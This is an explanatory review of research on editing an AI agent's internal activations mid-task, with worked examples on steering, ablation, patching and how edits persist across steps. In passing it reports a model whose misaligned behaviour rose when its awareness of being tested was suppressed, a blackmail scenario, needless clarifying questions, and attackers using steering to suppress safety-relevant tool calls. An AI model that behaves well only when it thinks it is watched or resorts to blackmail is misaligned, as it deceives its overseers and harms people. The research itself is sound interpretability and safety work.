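# Risks of editing an AI agent's internal decision in the middle of a task

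## What does it mean to edit an agent's decision during a task?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result, and chooses again until the task ends. The model computes long lists of numbers as it runs, and researchers can often use them to predict the agent's next action. They can also change the numbers during the run so that the agent does something else. Such a change is an edit, and an edit meant to replace a choice the agent has already settled on is an override. Unlike a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, an agent keeps working after the edit and can still read its earlier reasoning.

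### The agent loop

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, write the loop down compactly. A first prompt P₀ describes the task. At step t the model reads the prompt Pₜ and writes a completion Cₜ. A parser, which is ordinary software, picks the action out of that text. The environment carries the action out and sends back some text Fₜ, and the next prompt is everything so far joined together:

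Pₜ₊₁ = (Pₜ, Cₜ, Fₜ)

A step is one round of reasoning, action and result, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt. Many agents write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. In this scheme, the chain of thought is part of Cₜ, so it stays in the prompt for every later step.

Suppose an agent answers customers' emails for a shop, and a customer asks whether she can return an opened item. The agent can search the shop's policy pages or answer from memory, and it has just written that it remembers the policy well enough to answer. The shop's operator would prefer a search. The operator could block the reply, so that the software returns an error instead of sending it, or insert a message telling the agent to search. Both interventions reach the agent as text that stays in the prompt, where the agent reads it at every later step and a human can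 find it in the log. The operator could also edit the model's internal numbers to make it search. The edit itself adds no text, so the prompt shows only that the agent searched right after writing that it could answer from memory.

### Hidden states and the key-value cache

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of often a thousand or more numbers, called its hidden state or activation. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

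A run has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the existing text. In decoding, it produces new tokens one at a time, and each becomes part of the text that later tokens depend on. To avoid recomputing every earlier hidden state for each new token, the software stores two vectors per layer for each earlier token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. The model compares each new token with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses their values.

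If someone changes a token's hidden state as it leaves layer 18, the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the changed state. The cache stores these keys and values, and later tokens attend to them, so an edit at a single token can influence text that the model writes hundreds of tokens later.

### Three ways to change a hidden state

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state. Turner and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name activation addition. In symbols:

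h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction and α is the strength, or dose. To steer between choice A and choice B, a researcher collects hidden states from examples in which the model chose A and from examples in which it chose B, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out in the subtraction.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. In two examples where the shop's agent searched, they were (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). In two examples where it answered from memory, they were (0, 2) and (2, 4), with mean (1, 3). Subtracting the memory mean from the search mean gives the steering direction v = (3, −1). Suppose also that the agent searches whenever its state is closer to the search mean than to the memory mean. Its state is now (1.5, 3), which is much closer to the memory mean, so it is about to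 answer from memory.

- With α = 0.25 the state moves to (2.25, 2.75). That is still closer to the memory mean, and the agent answers anyway.
- With α = 0.5 it moves to (3, 2.5), which is closer to the search mean, and the agent searches.
- With α = 4 it lands on (13.5, −1). The rule still gives "search", but this state is far from anything in the examples, and a real model might produce nonsense there.

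The second number also moved, from 3 to 2.5 at the middle dose. If the model uses that number for something else, such as the politeness of the reply, the edit has changed that too. Real hidden states have far more dimensions, and the layers above do not follow a simple nearest-mean rule, but both problems still occur.

Ablation removes a hidden state's component along a chosen direction. Suiche's *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes* gives the usual formula, h′ = h − α(h·d)d, where d is a direction of length one and h·d measures how much of the hidden state h points along it. At α = 1, the component along d is removed completely, and a state that had no such component is unchanged. In the shop example, full ablation of the direction v turns (1.5, 3) into (1.05, 3.15). The agent still answers from memory, because deleting what the model encodes along a direction doesn't necessarily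 make the agent choose the other option.

In patching, a researcher takes a run in which the agent did search, saves its hidden state at some layer and token, and writes it over the state in the current run. This avoids having to estimate a direction, but the copied vector also contains everything else it encoded, including details of a different customer's email.

### How often, and aimed at what

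Anyone editing a decision must also choose the tokens at which to apply the edit. Some methods change one hidden state once, at the end of prefill, and then let the model generate without further edits. Others add a vector at every token the model generates. Both are called steering, though they are quite different interventions on an agent.

Rahn and colleagues steer at every generated token to change a general trait of the agent. Their agent plays a simple game in which it presses one of two buttons each round and receives a random reward. It tends to commit to one button after a few rounds, even when both give the same average reward. Raising the sampling temperature, the standard way to make a model's word choice more random, hardly changed this before the model stopped producing valid actions. The researchers then recorded hidden states just before each choice, sampled 25 completions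 from each point to measure how spread out the agent's choices were, and built a vector that gives more weight to states with a wide spread. Adding that vector made the agent express more uncertainty and explore more. They let the steered agent play later rounds, so this is an activation edit whose consequences are allowed to unfold. However, the vector did not specify which button to press. An override in the same game would make the agent press the second button in a round when it was about to press the first.

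### Why anyone would do this

The practical appeal of editing a decision is clearest in tool use. Small models often fail to call a tool when they need one, and *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens even though their hidden states contain the information needed to decide. The study mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At layer 18, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a hidden state) almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that did not, scoring 0.9996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the model called a tool in only 11% of the cases that needed one.

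The Activation Steering Adapter makes at most one edit per request, after the model has read the prompt and before decoding begins. It takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 18. A small classifier sorts the request into mathematics, code, search or translation, and a probe for that domain estimates the probability that a tool is needed. The adapter adds a steering vector if the probability is high, subtracts it if the probability is low, and does nothing if it is in between. The vector combines two differences of means, one for the domain and one for all domains together.

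On MTU-Bench, a benchmark for tool use, the model's F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.50. F1 combines the share of needed calls that the model made with the share of its calls that were needed. The model called a tool on 5% of the requests that needed none, down from 15%. The adapter takes up about 20 kilobytes and does not change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common way of training a small add-on to a model's weights. The better of two LoRA versions reached a higher F1, 0.57, but it took up about 19 megabytes and called a tool on 46% of the requests that needed none. A random vector of the same length as the steering vector did not raise the share of needed calls that the model made, so the improvement depended on the steering vector's direction.

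The edited model still missed nearly two-thirds of the calls it should have made. The share of calls with a valid format fell from 100% to 88%, and the share naming a correct tool fell from 96% to 74%, although Wang and colleagues describe the quality of the calls as stable. The test set also appears to be small. The published rates are consistent with 96 requests of each kind, which would make the whole improvement 23 extra correct calls.

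The evidence on overrides has a more basic gap. The adapter pushes in whichever direction the probe reads, so it strengthens a signal that the model has but fails to act on, whereas an override has to push against such a signal. The closest the study comes to this is a run in which Wang and colleagues removed the check on the probe and added the vector to every request. The model then called a tool on half of the requests that needed none, so the vector can force an unneeded action. The researchers scored each response by itself and ran no later steps, so we don't know how such a call affects the rest of a task. They warn that an attacker could use the same method to suppress a tool call that safety depends on.

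### Whether laboratories run such edits

The most direct evidence about products in use comes from Anthropic, which released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the launch version of the accompanying document, in which Anthropic described a safeguard for requests about building frontier language models. The safeguard, invisible to the user, would make the model less effective through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". AI researchers complained, and that same week an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that such requests would from then on visibly go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

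The revised text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the first safeguard only as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could equally mean steering or a small fine-tuned add-on that the software switches on when needed. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Claude Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. For the version that went live, Anthropic reports no increase in apparent distress compared with the unmodified model, which is a narrower claim than saying the reasoning failures had stopped. The replacement works from outside the model. A classifier detects the topic, and the software then blocks the request or hands it to the other model and tells the user.

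Anthropic does edit activations in testing before release. Its researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 behaves well partly because it can tell when someone is testing it. They weakened directions linked to that awareness, at every layer, and ran the model through 200 simulated scenarios. For comparison, they also steered with five directions taken from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Weakening one of the three awareness directions clearly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, and its misaligned behavior increased. The researchers were again targeting a trait and did not try to replace any single choice.

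Reading activations is more common in practice than changing them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run probes on their deployed models to catch attempts to get around safeguards. These probes read the hidden state without changing it.

In mid-2026, Anthropic was using activation edits in pre-release testing. It had also briefly run a modification, which may or may not have been steering, in a public product. It did not describe overriding an agent's individual choices in deployment. Its documents don't show what OpenAI and Google do, or what Anthropic has done since.

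### Four risks

Suppose the operator's override works, and the shop's agent searches the policy pages when it had been about to answer from memory. Its transcript now contains an argument for one action followed by a different action, and the rest of its plan may no longer make sense. At the next step, the agent may treat the search as a mistake and answer from memory after all. The added direction may also have unintended effects on other behavior, much as the adapter's calls named the wrong tool more often. And a test of the override may pass for the wrong reason, because a change of that size in any direction would have caused a search, or because the agent was going to search anyway.

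## Is there a settled decision inside the agent to edit?

Saying that the shop's agent has "decided" to answer from memory, when it is about to do so, makes three claims: its hidden state predicts that action, the state causes the action, so that changing the state changes the action, and the choice is final, so that the agent would have kept to it if left alone. A hidden state may predict an action only because it encodes the customer's question. Even if the state does lead the agent toward answering, the agent may still choose differently after one more sentence of reasoning. Researchers have a lot of evidence for prediction, mixed evidence for causation and very little on whether choices are final.

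### Predicting the choice

Models often encode an answer before they reason about it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and told them to think step by step. They then tried to predict the final answer from the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning began. Their probe, a difference of means built like the steering vectors described earlier, scored above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance. It did worst on logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88, where reasoning helped the models most. Esakkiraja and colleagues have decoded the choice to call a tool at a similarly early point.

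Probes can also predict further ahead. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did household tasks in a text simulation, and probes predicted three steps in advance that an attempt would fail, with a score of 0.989. These probes predicted the outcome of the attempt, not which action the agent would take.

Probes may score this high because the hidden state contains a lot of information about the prompt, and the prompt often determines what the model will do. If the shop's agent nearly always answers questions about opened items from memory, a probe that only detects whether the email is about an opened item will predict the agent's actions well. Editing what that probe detects would change how the model encodes the email, but might not change its choice.

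Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found a way to test for a settled decision. For each tool, they took two or three requests that called for it and averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token to get a "tool vector". They then predicted which tool a new request needed by finding the tool vector closest to its hidden state. This worked, but a separate text model given only the request did about as well. So they shuffled the order in which the prompt listed the tools, which leaves the request unchanged but sometimes changes the model's call. A predictor given only the request cannot predict those changes.

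At the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, the closest tool vector matched the call the model made under that order 172 times and the call it made under the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed the test the researchers had set in advance. No model passed at the middle layers. So in two of the three models, the prediction may have come entirely from the request.

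*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports three similar failures of probes meant to warn of harmful behavior before it happens. In the first, a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned coding model from its original version never crossed its warning threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply. In the second, probes on a Llama model identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly, at 0.999, but the best probe for the model's future behavior was right only 5.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common outcome. The third test used emotion vectors in a scenario where a Gemma model could resort to blackmail. The vectors had a sensible meaning, but their steering effects looked less specific when compared with those of vectors for cats, weather, sports and geography.

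### Changing the tool's name

Wu and colleagues also used their tool vectors to switch the model from one tool to another. They steered with the difference between the two tool vectors, at strength 0.7. They edited only the last prompt token, once, before the model wrote anything.

A list of 15 tools gives 210 ordered pairs of a current tool and a target. Across eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the edited model wrote the target's full name in 56 to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, while the unedited model named the target in at most 1%. In the three models the researchers examined most closely, random vectors of the same length switched the tool in no more than 3 of the 210 pairs.

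Unlike the edits described so far, this one targets a particular option, as an override must. But the prompt had already opened the tool call, so the model only had to fill in a name. Most of the targets also didn't suit the request, and the researchers didn't score whether the resulting call was useful.

These edits were made at the last layer. An edit reaches the key-value cache only through the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it, so the edit changes only the probabilities for the next token. The model then continues from the unedited prompt plus whatever first token it produced.

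Four of the 15 tools have names that begin with "get": get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions. If the user asks about the weather and the edit pushes toward get_news, the edit raises the probability of "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then completes the name as get_weather. An edit therefore can't switch the model between tools in any of the 12 pairs within this group. From each of the other 11 tools, an edit can switch the model to at most one of the four, which rules out another 33 pairs and leaves 165 of the 210. The three strongest models switched in 161 to 163 of those 165.

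That rate is high, but writing the target's first token into the output worked on even more pairs. This suggests that the edit at the last layer sets the model's first token and may leave unchanged whatever led the model to prefer one tool over another.

The middle layers offer better evidence that a choice exists before the model writes the tool's name. Wu and colleagues removed from the steering direction every part that directly raises the score of any tool's name. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched. At the middle layers where steering had its greatest advantage over raising the name's score, 92 to 100% of the switches remained. Those layers therefore contain something other than the name itself that influences which tool the model names.

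Middle-layer steering, the more interesting edit, is weak in realistic conversations. Wu and colleagues took stored conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for airlines and shops, and had three models continue each one at a single tool call. Last-layer steering moved the call to the target in 31 to 43% of 1,138 trials, while middle-layer steering did so in only 6 to 13%. Random vectors did so in at most 2 trials at either depth. GPT-4o had produced the conversations, and the three smaller models made only one call in each, so nobody ran the later steps. The researchers list steering inside a live agent loop as untested.

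### Ask or act

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied a choice much closer to the shop example. Their agent gets a one-line task, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace with three items. It must reply in one line with either an action or a question to the user. Some models ask which draft the user means even when only one is addressed to Sam. The researchers propose treating each correction by a supervisor as a label that marks a moment when something inside the model went wrong. In the experiments, a fixed rule acted as the supervisor, and human annotators checked its verdicts. To be usable, a model had to ask needless questions on some clear requests and act directly on others, and only five of the 13 model families they tried were usable.

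A probe at the last prompt token predicted needless questions almost perfectly. On one model, though, a predictor that used only the content of the prompt scored 0.93 to 0.99, so the researchers rested their case on an edit. They set the hidden state's component along the probe's direction d to a chosen value c and left the rest alone:

h′ = h + (c − h·d)d

If needless questions average 4 along d and direct actions average 1, setting c to 1 gives the state a value typical of acting. Edits to the acting average turned only 12 to 20% of needless questions into actions in four of the five families, but 75% in the fifth, Phi-4. Setting c to −2 would move the state another 3 units, as far past the acting average as the needless questions were above it. Edits of this size turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions. On the Qwen model, 95% of the edited replies acted on the correct item.

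So editing along a single direction can reverse this choice, but usually only when the edit pushes the state well past the values that go with acting. Other parts of the hidden state probably still push the agent toward asking the question. The comparison with random directions is also weaker than it looks. Edits along random directions changed the choice in at most 1 of 74 episodes, but the researchers ran them only at the milder setting. The two groups have nearly the same average along a random direction, so those edits hardly moved the state.

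The study also shows that a signal that predicts a model's decision may not cause it. On the Qwen model, the probe scored well above chance even at the earliest layers, but the edit had no effect at layers 12 and 20, then changed 23% of cases at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. In four of the five families, the hidden state also correctly encoded that the request was clear, even when the model went on to ask a needless question. Editing that component seems the obvious way to stop such questions, but it made almost no difference in the two families where it was tested.

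With the right direction, the edit reduced Qwen's failures per 200 episodes from between 86 and 95 to between 16 and 24. The researchers applied it only when the probes indicated both that the request was clear and that the model was about to ask a question. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the results slightly worse.

### A trait in a longer task

Those episodes ended after a line or two. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) edited an agent that could take up to five turns. The agent ran on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, and its tools, which included web search, code execution and a way to ask the user for help, returned stored results instead of live ones. Yap ran 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, one without an edit and 35 with one, for 1,800 rollouts. The edits targeted five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use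 tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference to the user.

To build the vectors, Yap first trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Yap then trained a probe to predict a trait from these features and converted the probe's weights back into a direction in the hidden state. At strength 2, the autonomy vector cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. At strength 5, the agent stopped calling tools altogether.

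All five vectors mainly moved the agent away from asking, even though they pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so they didn't give five separate controls. What the agent did instead varied by vector. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, which it had never done unedited. With the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

Yap compared a probe for risk with a probe for tool use. Both came from the same layer and the same autoencoder, and they accounted for almost the same share of the variation in their labels (0.795 and 0.792). The tool-use vector made the agent take more actions, but according to Yap, the risk vector only suppressed behavior, so its direction predicts the trait without causing it.

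The general point is sound, but this example is weak evidence for it. The risk vector did change the agent's behavior, by largely stopping it from asking questions. In Yap's comparison across traits, it also had a small positive effect on other tool calls at strength 2 (0.26 standard deviations, against 0.62 for the tool-use vector). With 50 scenarios, the gap between those two effects could be chance. Yap doesn't report results for a random vector, so we can't tell whether the risk direction itself reduced the questions or a push of that size in any direction would have.

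Conversely, a direction can apparently control a choice without clearly encoding it. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, steering vectors made five models call tools more often or less often, but the hidden states at steps with a tool call did not align neatly with those vectors.

### Where single-layer edits did nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid toward a goal, one square at a time. A decoder trained on the model's hidden states after reasoning predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 42% from the states before reasoning and 25% for guessing.

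They then tried patching. They made pairs of grids with the agent or the goal in a different place, so that the best moves differed, and copied hidden states from one run into the other at a single layer. They tested three layers and four sets of tokens, and the agent's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

Copying the states at all layers at once did change the move, but only when done at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Neither result locates a decision, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like giving it a different grid, and replacing everything at that last token is much like copying the move.

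Cox and colleagues had a similar failure with the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. In their five smaller models, steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random perpendicular directions. In GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect, even on the task where their probe scored above 0.9. They suspect that a reasoning model works out most of its answer while it writes the chain of thought, so the answer a probe can read beforehand has little influence. Both failures come from a single model, and Arghal and colleagues tried only three layers, so it is too soon to conclude that single-layer edits cannot work on reasoning models in general.

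### When the choice forms

If a choice forms at a particular moment, an edit has to arrive in time. Yap tested this by adding the autonomy vector during prefill only, during decoding only, or during both. These are the averages per scenario at strength 2:

| When the vector was added | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
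| Decoding only | 0.74 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Prefill only | 0.24 | 1.16 | 42% |
| Both | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |

Steering during decoding alone had no statistically significant effect, and Yap infers that the model commits to a decision during prefill, before it generates any text. The table gives some reason to doubt this. If the commitment were complete by the end of prefill, steering during decoding should add nothing, yet the agent made nearly twice as many other tool calls when the vector was present in both phases as when it was present in prefill alone. The two edits also differ in size even at the same strength, because steering during prefill shifts every token of a long prompt, while steering during decoding shifts only the tokens that the model generates.

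The null result is also narrow, because Yap tried decoding-only steering for just one trait, at strengths 1 and 2. With 50 scenarios per condition, the true effect could be as large as about 0.4 standard deviations even when the measured effect is close to zero. For comparison, the effect of prefill-only steering at the same strength was 0.61.

The architecture may matter as well. Three out of every four layers in this model have no ordinary key-value cache and instead compress everything read so far into a running summary of fixed size. Yap's explanation is that this summary carries the commitment forward. Edits during decoding do work in some models with an ordinary cache. Cox and colleagues changed answers by steering only at generated tokens, as Rahn and colleagues did with their button-pressing agent. But Cox and colleagues also steered the answer's own tokens, so part of their effect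 may come from pushing the model directly toward "yes" or "no".

Even if Yap is right about this model, an agent goes through prefill again whenever a new tool result arrives. It could therefore form a new commitment during prefill at every step, so an edit at one step might not determine the decision at the next.

### Would the agent have kept to it?

Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, the model changed at most 20% of its answers, so it rarely needed the reasoning to reach them. Then they replaced the reasoning with a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. On questions about anachronisms, where the probe had been nearly perfect, the models now changed 52 to 78% of their answers. Cox and colleagues say the early answer is held "defeasibly",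 meaning that the model keeps it unless something in the text counts against it. An agent reads new text at every step, so the next search result could easily change an answer held in this way.

Probe readings taken over time suggest that choices develop gradually. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* applied a probe at every token of a reasoning model's chain of thought and found that the whole sequence of readings distinguished the model's possible future behaviors better than a single reading did.

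Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to measure commitment in an agent directly. They ran the same question ten times with some randomness and took the hidden state at the end of a given step in each run. They then averaged the similarity over all 45 pairs of runs:

commitment = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The main agent ran on Llama-3.1-70B and answered 100 questions from HotpotQA by searching for documents. When its hidden states at step 4 were more alike, the ten runs varied less in length (correlation −0.35). The researchers found the same pattern in two other models and on a second set of questions.

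Similarity measures stability, and an agent can be consistently wrong. Similarity averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The link between similarity and run length disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

Another, simpler explanation for the runs looking alike is that they read the same text. If ten copies of the shop's agent all search for the returns policy and read the same page, that shared text will make both their hidden states and their next steps similar. Mehta and Datta checked this by comparing the texts that the runs had retrieved. Overlap in those texts predicted the variation in run length better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once they accounted for this overlap, the hidden states had no significant predictive value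 left (0.09).

To hold the evidence fixed, one experiment gave the agent identical context up to step 3, then added either an instruction to commit to a strategy or neutral filler of the same length. The instruction made the hidden states more alike and reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with the filler. It didn't make the answers more accurate, and the reduction compared with the ordinary agent was not statistically significant. The instruction only edited the text. Steering, tested on just five questions, made the runs more consistent on two but not on the other three, and it sometimes disrupted the reasoning.

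A more basic limitation for someone planning an override is that the measure compares separate runs, while an override happens within one. All ten runs could agree at step 4, and the agent could still drop its plan in every one of them after the next search result. Premature commitment would look like an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its course, and Mehta and Datta say they never observed this.

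### What would make it a decision

"The agent's decision to answer from memory" refers to something an operator can edit only if several conditions hold. First, the probe has to distinguish between runs in which the agent read the same email but acted differently. Otherwise it may only be detecting the email. Second, an edit at the probe's layer and token has to make the agent search, while a random vector that moves the state equally far does not. The edit should also affect more than the first token of the tool's name. Finally, unedited copies of the agent that continue from the same point should nearly always answer from memory, even after they write more reasoning.

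The ask-or-act direction in Zavattari and colleagues' study comes closest to meeting the causal condition, though it was tested in very short episodes and without a random control of matching size. For the last condition, an operator could sample the agent repeatedly, as Rahn and colleagues did to build their vector. If 24 of 25 copies of the shop's agent answer from memory, an operator who makes the agent search has overridden a decision. If the copies split 13 to 12, the agent had not yet decided, and the same edit only settles an open choice.

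## How does one edit affect the steps that follow?

An edit can affect an agent's later steps in three ways. The model may write a different token, which stays in the text it reads from then on. The keys and values stored for the edited token may change, so later tokens attend to something different even if the text is the same. The agent may also take a different action, whose result enters the next prompt. For example, when an operator makes the shop's agent search, the transcript gains a search call and a policy page, and the key-value cache keeps altered entries for the token where the operator intervened.

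How long an override lasts depends on whether text, results or cache entries carry it forward. Text and results last as long as the agent's framework, the software that runs its loop, keeps them in the prompt. Cache entries last only until the framework clears them.

### A single edit early in the reasoning

*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the effects of one edit can extend. The researchers used three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, and did most of their tests on the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. They gave the model a harmful request, let it write the first three tokens of its chain of thought, added a vector to the third token's hidden state at layer 20, and let it write the rest without further edits.

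The vector started as the difference of means, at the third token, between the safe and unsafe responses in 170 pairs. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt. Further training adjusted the vector so that adding it made safe continuations more probable and unsafe ones less probable.

On 273 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, the edit raised the share of fully safe outputs from 29% to 82%. An output counted as fully safe only if a separate model judged both the reasoning and the answer to be safe. On 450 requests from the same source as the training prompts, the share rose from 47% to 75%. An adapted version of an older method, which steers several layers continuously, reached 65% on the first set and 70% on the second. A human annotator checked 100 pairs of outputs from each set and found that the safe share rose from 33% to 87% on the first and from 41%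 to 63% on the second.

The edit targeted the model's general tendency to refuse, and each test ended with one answer and involved no tools. But the model wrote everything after the edit freely, so the researchers could study how the edit affected the rest of the response.

They generated four versions of each response. One had no edit and one had the full edit. In the token-only version, they left the hidden state alone and replaced the next token with the one that the edited model had written. In the state-only version, they edited the hidden state but forced the model to write its original next token. After that one token, the model continued freely in every version. These are the changes in the share of safe outputs, in percentage points, compared with no edit:

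| Version | Hidden state | Next token | StrongREJECT | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit | Edited | From the edited run | +50.7 | +27.3 |
| Token only | Unedited | From the edited run | +49.6 | +26.8 |
| State only | Edited | Original | −0.2 | +0.7 |

Changing one token produced about 98% of the gain, and with the original token restored, the edited hidden state produced almost none. The model usually opened with "Okay, so I'm", and in 256 of the 272 responses the researchers checked, the edit changed "I" to "the". An operator could have got nearly the same effect by typing "the" into the reasoning, without editing any activations. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' tool-switching experiment, writing the first token of the target tool's name worked on more pairs than the edit did.

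A separate measurement is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues kept the text fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.093 at the edited token, 0.001 one token later and 0.0002 after that. But they used a vector about one-eleventh as long as in the main experiment, so a full-strength edit might take longer to fade.

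### When the edit arrives

The researchers also tried editing at other tokens. They first trained a separate vector for each of the first five tokens, then took the vector trained at the third token and applied it, at the same length, to each of the first nine. The table gives the gain on StrongREJECT in percentage points:

| Token edited | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
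| Vector trained at that token | +6 | +41 | +50 | 0 | −2 | | | | |
| Vector trained at the third token | +8 | +55 | +49 | +45 | +27 | +39 | +8 | +11 | +12 |

An edit at the fourth token works nearly as well as earlier edits if the vector is good (second row), although the first row alone suggests that the chance to intervene ends after the third token. Training at the fourth token was unreliable, with gains of 29, 6 and −0.5 points in three fresh attempts. A failed edit may therefore be due to a bad vector rather than bad timing. Even with the better vector, the gain was much smaller from the seventh token on.

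All of these edits took place during decoding, so they are evidence against treating Yap's null result for decoding-only steering as a general rule. They also show that editing may work poorly at the point where a behavior is easiest to detect. A probe for unsafe outputs improved from 0.71 at the third token to 0.75 at the fifth, while the effect of the edit fell by almost half.

Zhang and colleagues made the model begin with a neutral phrase, such as "First," or "First, let me think.", to test whether the position or the wording mattered. The most effective place to edit moved to the fourth token the model wrote after the phrase. The phrases also had a large effect without any edit. "First, let me think." alone raised the share of safe outputs from 28% to 78%, close to the 83% that the best edit achieved with the model's usual opening. Editing after one of these phrases added only 8 to 15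 points.

These models seem unusually sensitive to how their reasoning begins. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model outside the R1 family, already gave safe outputs about 80% of the time. In a single run, the best edit raised that rate by 6 points, and an edit at the fifth token lowered it by 5. An agent deep into a task has thousands of tokens of context, so changing one word there may have much less effect.

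### The cost to harmless requests

On 500 harmless instructions, applying the edit to every request raised the refusal rate from 5.3% to 10.7% and lowered the average usefulness score from 92.0 to 87.4 out of 100.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a gate, a linear classifier that uses the third token's hidden state before any edit to determine whether to apply the vector. They fitted it on 720 prompts and used another 180 to set a threshold at which it would apply the vector to at most 5% of harmless requests. With the gate, the model refused 5.4% of the harmless instructions and scored 91.9 for usefulness, while the gain on StrongREJECT was unchanged. Whenever the gate did not apply the vector, the output matched the unedited model's token for token.

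The gate could separate harmless requests from harmful ones fairly easily, because the harmless ones were everyday instructions, with a median length of nine words, that were nothing like the harmful ones. The shop's operator would need a gate that separates emails for which the agent should look up the answer from very similar emails it can safely answer from memory. Errors would also add up over a task. This gate fired on 4.7% of harmless requests. If a gate misfired that often at each step, independently, an agent would have about a 62% chance of at least one unneeded edit in 20 steps.

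### When the hidden state carries the edit

Despite the state-only result, an edit can sometimes carry over to later steps inside the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve describe one such case in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to read a series of moves and write the current state after each one. The states were elements of a small algebraic group, but a lamp is a simpler example. Suppose the model has written that the lamp is off, and the next move is to press the switch. The researchers leave the word "off" in the text but edit that token's hidden state to encode "on". The model will then write "on" if it works from the text, or "off" if it works from the edited state.

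The model followed the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit was not simply pushing it toward a fixed answer. In the first version, blocking a single attention link, from the edited token to the place where the model writes the next state, removed 94% of the effect.

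In the second version, the model wrote the whole sequence itself and followed the edited branch about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. But only the first of those states had to depend on the edited hidden state, because after writing it, the model could continue from text that already reflected the edit.

The two studies' results probably differ because later tokens relied on the edited token in only one of them. Shih and colleagues had trained their model to look back at the edited token for the current state. In *REACT*, the edited token was usually "so", and nothing later in the response depended on looking it up. An edit to the shop's agent might last longer at a token that later steps depend on, such as an order number, than at a connecting word, but nobody has tested this in an agent.

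Other experiments fall between these two. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models at only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the control that steering at every token gives, and it reduced accuracy less. It even changed the format of final answers to mathematics problems, which the models write only after long reasoning. When the task was to give the answer in plain text instead of the models' usual box, the edit worked better than a written instruction.

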